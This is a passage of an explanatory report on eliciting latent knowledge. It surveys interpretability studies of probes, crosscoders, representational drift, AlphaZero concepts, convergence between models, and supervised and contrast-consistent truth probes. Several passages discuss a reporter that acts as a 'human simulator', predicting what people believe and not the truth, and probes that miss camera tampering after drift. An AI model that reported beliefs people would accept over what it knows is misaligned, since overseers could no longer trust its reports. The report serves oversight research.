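| After black plays c4 | White | Black | Yours | Black | Yours |

The disc on d5 stays the same colour, but its label changes with every move. The disc on d4 changes colour with every move but keeps the label "yours", because the player who has just moved has just captured it.

A linear probe cannot convert "mine or yours" into "black or white", even if the network also represents whose turn it is. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1. A linear probe computes *um* + *vt* + *b* for fixed numbers *u*, *v* and *b*, and should give a positive result for black discs and a negative one for white discs. The results for the two cases of a black disc (*m* and *t* both 1, or both −1) add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be positive. The results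 for the two cases of a white disc also add up to 2*b*, so *b* must also be negative, which is impossible.

Both teams also tested whether the network uses its record of the board, by changing the activations and checking which moves it then predicted. At the start of a game, for example, black can play c4, d3, e6 or f5. Suppose an experimenter shifts the activations so that d4 changes from "yours" to "mine". With a black disc on d4, the legal moves would be e6, f5 and f6. If the network uses the record, it should stop predicting c4 and d3 and start predicting f6. In the experiments, the predictions generally changed to fit the altered board. Li and colleagues included boards that no legal game can reach, for which the network could not have memorised the right moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the activations just by adding a vector along the direction their probe had found.

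This is a mild ontology mismatch. Translating the network's concepts into ours only requires reversing the labels when white is to move. Even so, a standard method gave poor results with the labels "black" and "white", and researchers could easily have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board. They found the better labels by considering what would be useful for predicting moves by either player, and they could confirm them because they had the true board for every position.

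A network that uses the board to predict moves may still not use it when it learns something else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, then fine-tuned networks (trained them further) on a small number of labelled games. A network that relied on the board should then give the same label to any two games that lead to the same position. On this test, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one that started from random weights scored 0.708. The trained networks also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves.

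These results are compatible with the successful interventions, which tested the network on the task it was trained for. They suggest that a representation can control a network's predictions in one task without shaping what the network learns in another.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test in physics, where the difference between a good forecast and a good theory is familiar. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that increases with the masses of the sun and the planet, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and decreases with the square of the distance *r* between them.

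"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" describes a transformer with 109 million weights, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, that predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it to output the strength of the force on a planet, and applied it to five random samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies. For each sample, a program searched for the formula that best matched the network's outputs.

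| Source | Force is proportional to | Does it depend on distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² | Yes |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) | Yes |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) | No |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) | No |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) | Yes |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) | No |

No two formulas agree, and three of them imply that doubling a planet's distance from the sun would not change the force. The same program found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned a collection of rules of thumb instead of one law.

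That conclusion fits the evidence but goes a little beyond it. The formulas describe the answers of a fine-tuned network, not the contents of its activations. If those answers were poor, the program would still have returned a formula for each sample, and there would be no reason to expect the formulas to match. The experiment is strong evidence that the network did not readily extend its knowledge of orbits to forces, but weaker evidence that it contained five different theories of gravity.

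### What made a network Newtonian

In the follow-up paper *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified conditions under which a transformer does represent forces. They began with how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained network's tokens for position, they got an R² of 0.86 (the share of the variation that the probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect). The network represented positions only roughly, and calculating a force requires accurate distances.

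They therefore trained new transformers on single planets, with coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors in such networks build up quickly when each prediction becomes the input for the next, so they added random noise to the positions during training to make the networks more robust. The new networks predicted orbits more accurately but still did not become Newtonian.

What made the difference was how many past positions the network could see. Newton's law allows a prediction from only two, the current position **r**₁ and the one before it, **r**₀:

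**r**₂ ≈ 2**r**₁ − **r**₀ − (Δ*t*)² *GM* **r**₁/|**r**₁|³

Here Δ*t* is the time between positions and *GM* is the strength of the sun's gravity. Suppose a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1, with *GM* = 1 and Δ*t* = 0.2. If it has moved from (0.9801, −0.1987) to (1, 0), the formula gives its next position as (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

| Positions the network can see | R² of probes for the force | R² of probes for the shape of the ellipse |
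|---|---|---|
| 2 | **0.999** | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | **0.998** |

Networks with short and long views thus learned different descriptions of the same orbits, and Liu and colleagues found a fairly sharp transition between the two as they varied the length of the view. A likely reason is that a longer view lets a network average out noise. In the example above, gravity changes the planet's next position by only 0.04, while the noise that worked best in training was typically about 0.1 per coordinate. A network that fits an ellipse through 100 positions is much less sensitive to an error in any one of them. The ellipse-fitting networks also made more accurate long-range predictions than the Newtonian ones, so training to minimise the loss did not push them towards what a physicist would consider the deeper theory.

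The figures of about 0.9 call for caution because each description contains the information needed for the other. In this simplified setting, the force depends only on the planet's position, and two successive positions determine the whole ellipse. A moderately successful probe for forces therefore need not mean that a network has a second, Newtonian prediction mode. Liu and colleagues also did not alter a network's representation of the force to see whether the planet's predicted path would bend, the kind of test that settled the question in Othello. They speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

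### A map that new cities did not join

A network that has learned a good map of its world may still fail to place facts from later training on that map. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used the coordinates of 5,075 real cities to create seven kinds of question, such as the distance between two cities, the angle that three cities form, or whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others. The transformers received only code numbers for the cities and the correct answers, never the coordinates.

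Networks that were each trained on a single kind of question arranged the cities very differently. Training on distances produced threads, training on angles produced a flat sheet, and training on compass directions produced a set of fragments. Park notes that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for". Here, linear probes could recover the coordinates from most of these arrangements, so their success revealed little about how much the networks differed.

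Training on two or three kinds of question made the networks more alike. Park compared them using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard similarity measure on which 1 means that two networks arrange the cities in the same way apart from rotation and scale. Even networks that had no kind of question in common scored about 0.85. A network trained on all seven kinds arranged the cities in a recognisable map of the world. These results support the hope that varied training pushes different models towards shared concepts, though all the networks had the same design.

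Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task network on questions about them. If the network used one map for every task, learning a new city's location from one kind of question should have helped it answer the other kinds. Fine-tuning on angle questions did help with the others, but after fine-tuning on distance questions, the network could use the new cities only in questions about distance.

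Combining distance questions with another kind of question also hurt performance. Park fine-tuned networks on all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do about as well as the better of its two tasks. The pairs that included distance did worse than that. A probe trained on 4,000 of the ordinary cities placed the Atlantis cities fairly well when the fine-tuning had not involved distance, but its errors were nearly ten times as large when it had. Atlantis's location did not cause these errors, because a network that had seen Atlantis from the start of training placed the Atlantis cities as accurately as any others.

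The network used information about the new cities in some of its answers, but a probe that worked on the old cities could not recover it. Park proposes that fine-tuning on distance stores new cities in "hidden spaces" outside the shared map, but notes that the evidence is correlational and the mechanism is still unknown. For elicitation, the result suggests that a probe validated on old facts may be unreliable on facts that a model acquired later and in a different way.

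### From small networks to large ones

Experiments on these networks provide evidence about which concepts a predictor may use and how those concepts may change. They cannot show whether a reporter would become a direct translator or a human simulator. The networks' training data came from exact rules, not from a person who could be fooled, so training did not reward them for predicting a human's mistaken beliefs.

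Even in small networks, these experiments show that something can happen but not how often it does. Results vary with details that have no clear counterpart in a large model, such as constant attention or a view of exactly two positions. They also vary between similar networks. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy on modular addition arranged the numbers in circles, and how the rest solve the task is largely unexplored.

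The researchers also had a short list of plausible concepts to compare with the known truth, such as angles, "mine" and "yours", or the axes of an ellipse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes depend on such prior knowledge. A large model might use quantities that nobody has named, a mismatch that small networks on tidy tasks are unlikely to produce.

Some findings have parallels in larger models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. They found that the model uses a circuit of just 28 neurons both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. It used the same decimal machinery for both, although the researchers had expected it to use its separate representations of months and weekdays for the calendar questions. Arithmetic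 is unusually well suited to this kind of study, though, because the researchers could still check every answer.

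## Observations of concepts across checkpoints and across models

Researchers can run the same texts through two large language models, or two checkpoints of one model, and compare the activations, even without a known rule to check the models' concepts against.

### Ways to compare two networks

Comparing neuron by neuron does not work, because nothing makes the fiftieth neuron in one network do the same job as the fiftieth in another. Researchers instead compare how the networks arrange a set of *n* inputs. Let *X* be a table with a row for each input and a column for each activation in one network, and let *Y* be the same table for the other. After subtracting each column's average, the simplest version of centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure Park used to compare maps of cities, is:

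CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Each pair of bars means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Neighbour overlap is a more local measure. For each input, researchers find the *k* inputs with the most similar activations in each network and report the fraction that appear in both lists. If four of a sentence's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other, the overlap for that sentence is 0.4.

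Researchers can also fit a matrix *M* such that *XM* ≈ *Y* and test it on held-out inputs. Unlike the two scores, *M* could serve as a translation, but it still doesn't identify any of the concepts.

A crosscoder tries to supply the list of concepts. It assumes that activations are sums of many features, of which only a few are active at once, and it learns one dictionary of features for several checkpoints together. For a given input, it combines the activations *a*ᶜ from every checkpoint *c* into one list of feature strengths *f*, then tries to rebuild each checkpoint's activations from that list:

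*f* = σ(Σ *E*ᶜ*a*ᶜ + *b*) and *â*ᶜ = Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢᶜ + *b*ᶜ

The matrices *E*ᶜ do the combining, and σ here sets negative or small values to zero. The strength *f*ᵢ of feature *i* is the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own direction *d*ᵢᶜ for that feature. Training minimises:

Σ ‖*a*ᶜ − *â*ᶜ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢᶜ‖

The first sum measures the errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes the use of many features, and λ sets its weight. If a checkpoint doesn't use a feature, a long direction for that feature there would only add to the loss, so training shrinks it towards zero. To compare two checkpoints, researchers therefore divide the length of the feature's direction at the later one by the sum of both lengths. A result near 1 means the feature is new, a result near 0 means it has been lost, and a result near 0.5 means both checkpoints have it.

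The crosscoder treats a feature as shared between two checkpoints if it is active on the same inputs at both. The feature's direction can be completely different at each checkpoint, so a single probe may not detect it at both.

### From word fragments to grammar

Crosscoders made it possible to study which features a language model gains and loses while it learns grammar. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) examined three models with about a billion weights each, at checkpoints chosen around periods when the models' grammar scores or activations changed sharply.

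| Model | Checkpoints, by training tokens | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | Accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | Accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion, but activations kept changing |
| BLOOM-1B (multilingual) | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | Accuracy jumped at 6 billion and levelled off after 55 billion |

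The tests measure whether a model prefers a verb that agrees with its subject, so guessing would score 50 per cent. For each pair or triplet of checkpoints, the researchers trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer.

A feature can be present without affecting the answers, so they also estimated each feature's effect, defined as the change in log *p*(wrong verb) − log *p*(right verb) when the feature is set to zero. They divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total across all the compared checkpoints. A feature with effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 would have the profile (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). Since the profile ignores the sign of an effect, a feature that helped early and did harm later would look as though its role had continued.

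In Pythia, many of the features that mattered at 1 billion tokens detected specific word fragments. One, which responded to "-ans" in words such as "vans", had the profile (0.53, 0.33, 0.15) over the last three checkpoints. A feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students" and "bloggers", had the profile (0.02, 0.68, 0.30). Features for prepositions and for nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions", became important only by the end. The change did not go in only one direction, since a detector for the fragment "man", which also responded to "manned", mattered at 1 billion and 286 billion tokens but hardly at all at 4 billion.

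BLOOM showed a similar change across languages. After 6 billion tokens of training, it had separate features for some grammatical roles in English. Later, more of its features covered several languages, including one that responded to "boss", "chief" and their equivalents in French, Spanish and Hindi. By the end of training, the languages written in Latin script shared many more of their ten most important features. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of the features Hindi shared with the other languages were about punctuation.

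This is some evidence that ordinary training changes a model's concepts, and keeps changing them after the test scores stop improving. A model that treats "vans" as a word containing "-ans" divides up language differently from one that treats it as a plural noun. However, the later concepts are the ones that linguists already use, so this change should make the model easier to translate. Bayazit and colleagues could not interpret many of the early features. They also warn that annotators can easily mistake a feature for a stable, humanlike concept, and that there is no guarantee that people can understand all of a model's concepts.

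### An early turning point

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to a finer series of 32 checkpoints from two other Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some features existed in the random network before training and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens at Pythia's rate of about 2 million per step. This is in the middle of the period when the 1-billion-weight model learned agreement.

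Until then, the models had mainly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow it. Their loss had fallen to about the level that perfect knowledge of these frequencies would allow. After this point, simple features usually appeared before complex ones. Features that depend on the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that recognise a repeated sequence and help to continue it appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. There were many exceptions to this order. In a sample of 100 features, the correlation between a feature's complexity, as graded by a language model, and the time it peaked was only 0.31.

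Once features had formed, most lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints, but the features that mattered most for a given task could still change during training. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", three features each dominated the model's performance at different points in training. These features marked either the phrase between the noun and the verb or the end of that phrase.

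Most features changed direction drastically around step 1,000, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier directions. They then turned more slowly, and their directions at the end of training were still noticeably similar to those just after step 1,000. A probe fitted before step 1,000 would therefore probably be useless later. But many of these features hardly existed before step 1,000, so the right angle may partly reflect the lack of any meaningful earlier direction. The result is better evidence that features form quickly than that established concepts suddenly move.

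Other researchers measured the same models without identifying features. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, asked how many directions a model's activations effectively use. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction *i*, their measure is:

Effective number of directions = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

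Four directions with equal variance give 4. If one has 97 per cent of the variance and the other three have 1 per cent each, the result is about 1.2.

Training loss fell almost steadily in the OLMo and Pythia models, but the number of directions their activations spread across fell, rose and fell again. In a short "warmup" phase, the activations collapsed onto a few directions, and the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the number of directions grew two- to threefold, and the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. In the "compression-seeking" phase, the variance became concentrated in fewer directions again, and the models got better at questions that require a longer context. Li and colleagues saw signs of further expansion and compression late in the training of the 7-billion-parameter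 OLMo model.

These phases suggest when a model may be reorganising its representations, but they do not identify an ontological shift. A model could replace one set of concepts with another that has the same variances, and the measure would not change.

### Stable behaviour from changing neurons

A model may keep changing where it represents information it has already learned. Neuroscientists call this representational drift in animals, whose behaviour can stay the same while the neurons that produce it change. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) looked for the same thing in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, at 35 checkpoints between 4 billion and 2 trillion training tokens.

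He studied 169 elements of the Python programming language, such as the word "for" at the start of a loop. For each one, he generated prompts with the element in its normal role and prompts with the same word elsewhere, for instance in a comment. The element's "carriers" were the 5 per cent of neurons (7,373 out of 147,456) that responded most strongly to the difference. To measure noise, he generated every set of prompts twice. At a single checkpoint, the carriers from the two versions overlapped by 84 per cent, so only a turnover above 16 per cent counted as real change.

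For 16 of the elements, the grammar largely determines what comes next. After "for x in y", for example, Python requires a colon. At most of these points, the model's loss stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, 4 per cent of the way through training. Wilam then compared the rise in loss from removing the carriers with the rise from removing the same number of random neurons.

| Neurons removed | Checkpoint (training tokens) | Median extra loss |
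|---|---|---|
| Current carriers | 4 billion | 0.06 |
| Current carriers | 84 billion | 0.25 |
| Current carriers | 2 trillion | 0.40 |
| Carriers from 84 billion | 2 trillion | 0.14 (not clearly different from random neurons) |

An extra loss of 0.40 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a third. So the model came to depend more on its current carriers, while the old ones lost most of their importance. Only 14 per cent of the carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end. Wilam predicted before looking at the data that the carriers would settle, but for all 169 elements they were still changing at the last checkpoint.

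The change slowed, though, and 57 per cent of the neurons that left an element's set later returned, compared with 17 per cent of similar neurons that had also been outside it. Wilam thinks the best-supported explanation is that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training drifts among them. The study covers one training run. A third of the turnover came from neurons that narrowly crossed the 5 per cent cut-off, but stricter cut-offs gave the same result.

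Wilam also cites Yao and colleagues' study of subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B. The model's accuracy settled by step 2,000, but the attention components responsible for agreement kept changing. The number of important neurons fell from 555 to a few dozen, and that set then stayed mostly the same, so drift may depend on what researchers count as part of the mechanism.

### What drift does to a probe

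If a variable for "a loop starts here" has the same value on the same inputs and contributes to the same predictions, the model has kept the concept and moved it, so this kind of drift is not an ontological shift. One of Wilam's results looks more like a change in the concept itself. OpenCoder has different tokens for an indented "for" and a "for" at the start of a line. The overlap between their carriers rose from 44 to 59 per cent of the possible maximum, so the model came to represent the loop more and the particular token less.

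An old probe can fail as badly when a concept's direction changes as when the model loses the concept. Suppose a feature adds 2 units along a certain direction when tampering occurs, and the probe reports tampering whenever it reads more than 1 unit along that direction. If the feature's direction turns by 30 degrees, the probe reads 1.73 units and still works. At 60 degrees it reads exactly 1, so it no longer reports tampering, and at 90 degrees it reads 0.

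The checkpoint studies do not establish how quickly this happens in practice. Linear probes identified Wilam's Python elements with a median accuracy of at least 99.8 per cent at each of three checkpoints, so the information stayed readable, but this does not show that a single probe could keep reading it across checkpoints. His carriers are neurons inside the layers, whereas Ge and colleagues studied the layers' outputs, where feature directions turned only gradually after step 1,000. A probe on those outputs might stay accurate for some time and then degrade without warning.

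Engineers can refit the probe if they have labelled examples. If the concept has only moved, they may not need labels, because they could run ordinary text through both checkpoints, fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. This would help with ELK, where nobody can label the hardest cases. But a map that works on ordinary text may fail on rare events, much as probes fitted to real cities misplaced Park's invented ones. The map could also recover an old concept that the model no longer uses.

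Drift also complicates the proposal to keep a reporter honest by penalising changes to it between one predictor and the next. Even if every concept stayed the same, the reporter would have to change as the representations drifted, and would be penalised for it. Exempting changes that a linear map could account for would avoid much of this penalty.

### AlphaZero's chess concepts

Language models unsurprisingly acquire human concepts, since they learn from text that people wrote. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better test of whether a machine would arrive at them independently, because it learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network throughout a million training steps.

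They defined a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. Many came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written formula for judging positions. These included material (the value of the pieces), king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote another 116 themselves for patterns such as forks and pins. They fitted a new linear probe for each concept at each layer and checkpoint, always using positions from human games, so that a change in accuracy had to come from the network.

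A probe might succeed because a concept is easy to compute from the board. The researchers therefore fitted the same kind of probe to the network's raw input, and found that they could read many concepts more accurately from the activations than from the input. They also checked that the probes could not learn random numbers.

Many concepts became readable at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. Another training run gave very similar results. McGrath and colleagues then tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position from the human concepts. Early in training, material mattered most, and king safety and mobility became important only much later. However, AlphaZero's development did not repeat the history of human chess.

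The results are encouraging for translation because no human data pushed the network towards these concepts. But the probes could find only concepts the researchers had defined, and often predicted those incompletely. McGrath and colleagues also note that they measured correlation, not whether AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves.

A later study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. It compared AlphaZero's games with human games and found features that appeared only in AlphaZero's. It extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero's activations without human labels, and kept those that were new and that another AI system could learn. It then illustrated each concept with example positions. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied these positions and learned to apply the concepts.

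So people can sometimes learn an unfamiliar concept even if nobody has a word for it. This success is less general, though, because the researchers discarded any concept they could not teach to another machine. People can also test a chess idea by playing out the moves, whereas someone who learned a machine's concept for camera tampering might have no comparable way to check their understanding.

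### Whether different models converge

If capable models all tended towards the same concepts, a translation worked out for one model might help with the next. Huh and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, models' representations grow more alike as the models improve, even across different designs and between text and image models, because they approach a shared statistical model of the world. One reason to expect this is that some variables, such as natural latents, can be translated between any two agents that make the same predictions.

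*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence already overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. The main technical objection is that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons. One is the number of activations per layer, *d*. If two networks produce independent random activations with equal variance in every direction, their expected CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *n* is the number of inputs. With 1,024 activations and 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.5. With ten times as many inputs, they would score about 0.09. Neighbour overlap is much less affected, since its chance level for *k* neighbours is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 for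 ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

The other reason is that deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. There are 144 pairs of layers for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models. In the bound that Gröger and colleagues derive, the gain from luck grows with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of pairs, so it is about a quarter larger for the 48-layer models.

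To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled one model's inputs so that its activations no longer matched the other's, and recomputed the score each time with the same search over layers. They then counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced. After this correction, most of the trend in global measures such as CKA disappeared. The trend remained for neighbour overlap, but not for the distances between neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly represent the same inputs as close to each other, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

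That conclusion is already disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so they regard global convergence as an open question. They also note that the original hypothesis claims a strong kind of agreement, but its evidence is neighbour overlap, which is a much weaker kind. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes the related point that global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, since some depend on distances and others only on relations such as which points are nearest.

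A more sceptical study, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Average CKA was 0.864 for untrained models and only 0.612 for trained ones. The paper concludes that training makes models less alike and that the remaining similarity comes from their shared design and data. The untrained score shows that a CKA of about 0.6 is not impressive on its own. However, the trained models may still share things they have learned, because training can replace the similarity between random networks with a different, more meaningful one.

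The same study found that the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches an answer, and was greatest on hard problems that the models got wrong. For ELK, this suggests that two models could represent a question in much the same way and still use different methods to produce different answers.

Even perfect convergence would not show that models represent the world as it is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and relates the issue to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs both when a diamond is present and when a perfect fake is present, it might represent "diamond" or "diamond or perfect fake". Ten models trained on the same camera footage could all converge on the broader concept, and their agreement would then give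 false confidence.

### The same output from different insides

Conversely, networks with identical behaviour may have very different concepts. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns the pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The researchers can also draw each hidden neuron's activation as a picture and see how the network builds up the result.

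Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull but represent it differently internally. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which images evolved through an open-ended search instead of towards a fixed target. They trained the other to draw the same image using ordinary gradient descent. The evolved network had something close to what they call a unified factored representation, with one mechanism for each regularity in the picture and little interference between mechanisms. When they varied its weights, meaningful aspects of the image tended to change together. The trained network had a "fractured entangled representation", in which several disconnected mechanisms handled what should have been one concept, and changing one thing disturbed others.

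Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models have the same flaw. For example, a model might add numbers one way in calculus problems and another way in physics problems. A probe for one mechanism would then miss the other, and a reporter would face the same danger as when context determines which prediction mode a model uses. The effect would be worst in cases with few training examples, which probably include undetectable tampering.

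Their evidence comes from networks that each produce a single image, and they present the extension to language models as a hypothesis. Feucht and colleagues found a circuit in a Llama model that handles both sums and calendar questions, which is evidence against that hypothesis. The skull networks do show that networks with identical outputs need not have similar concepts. Kumar and colleagues think gradient descent might produce less fracture if it were used to search for novelty instead of a fixed target, and they do not blame the method itself.

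### What a similarity score says about translation

A reporter needs to recover particular facts, but a similarity score summarises everything in the activations, and gives most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose that networks store independent facts about the weather, the traffic and a diamond. A strongly stored fact has a standard deviation of 10, and a weakly stored one has a standard deviation of 1. With enough inputs to make chance similarity negligible, CKA gives these results:

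| Network A | Network B | CKA | Can a linear map find the diamond in B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather strongly, diamond weakly | Diamond strongly, weather weakly | **0.02** | Yes, exactly |
| Weather strongly, diamond weakly | Weather strongly, traffic weakly | **0.9999** | No |

By this measure, the two networks in the upper pair are almost maximally dissimilar, even though they contain the same information. The lower pair is almost identical, but B contains no information about the diamond.

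Real models keep important information in directions with little variance. When Li and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from Pythia-1B's final activations, its accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 83.8 to 84.9 per cent. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 22.5 per cent. A high CKA between two such models could therefore come largely from directions that matter little for their answers.

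Neighbour overlap avoids some of this problem. But like the guarantees for approximate natural latents, it is an average, so it can be high even when two models disagree completely about rare thefts. Both scores also ignore the order of the models, although translation can work in only one direction. For example, a coin's bias determines its more common side, but not the reverse.

Fitting a map each way between the two models and testing it on the facts of interest is more informative than either score, but it still does not show that the receiving model uses the information. *The Concept of Representation in ML* proposes that future versions of the convergence hypothesis should rely on a more active, task-based analysis. For two vault predictors, researchers could find the direction that means "stolen" in the first model's activations, translate it into the second model's, and shift the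 second model's activations along it. If the translation is right, the second model's forecasts should change to what would happen after a theft.

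## Tests of probes where the true answer is known

The simplest reporter is a linear probe that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Researchers can test one on questions whose answers they know by withholding some of those answers during training. The withheld answers stand in for answers that no human could supply.

### What a supervised probe learns

From the activations *h* that a statement produces, a supervised truth probe computes *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), its estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Each training statement has a label *y*, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Training chooses *w* and *b* to minimise the average of:

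−*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

The labels usually come from existing question sets with reference answers, so they record what people know. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what the *model* knows.

Truth and human opinion agree on every question that people can label correctly. Suppose the activations contain a number *t*, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a number *m*, which is 1 for statements that people would believe and −1 for the rest. In the training data, *t* always equals *m*, so a probe that computes σ(*at* + *cm*) has the same loss for any *a* and *c* with the same sum. If the sum is 4, the probe gives every true training statement a probability of 0.98. But it gives a true statement that people would reject a probability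 of 0.88 if *a* is 3 and *c* is 1, and only 0.12 if *a* is 1 and *c* is 3.

Engineers usually add a small penalty on large weights, which makes the probe rely more on whichever number the network stores at a larger scale. If the network stores *m* at twice the scale of *t*, the probe with the smallest penalty gets four fifths of its score from *m* and gives the unpopular truth a probability of 0.08. This probe is a small human simulator, even though all its training labels were correct.

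### Contrast-consistent search

One response is to search for the truth without labels by using its logical consistency, as Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. "Yes" and "no" can't both be the correct answer to a clear question, and they expected few other features of a language model to be consistent in this way.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and runs the model on two versions of it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activations from the first version and the average "No" activations from the second, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training minimises the average of:

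(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term rewards confidence, because without it a probe could output 0.5 for everything.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | **0.025** |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | **0.025** |

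To answer a question, the method averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which gives 0.875 for the top row and 0.125 for the bottom row. The two answers are opposite but have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues described a way to decide this without labels, but in their tests they reported the better of the two possible accuracies.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, CCS answered 71.2 per cent correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a supervised probe gave 83.7 per cent. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt as the accuracy of asking directly.

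The result closest to ELK came from prompts that began with wrongly answered questions, which might lead a model to keep answering wrongly. The prompts had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the CCS probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinions

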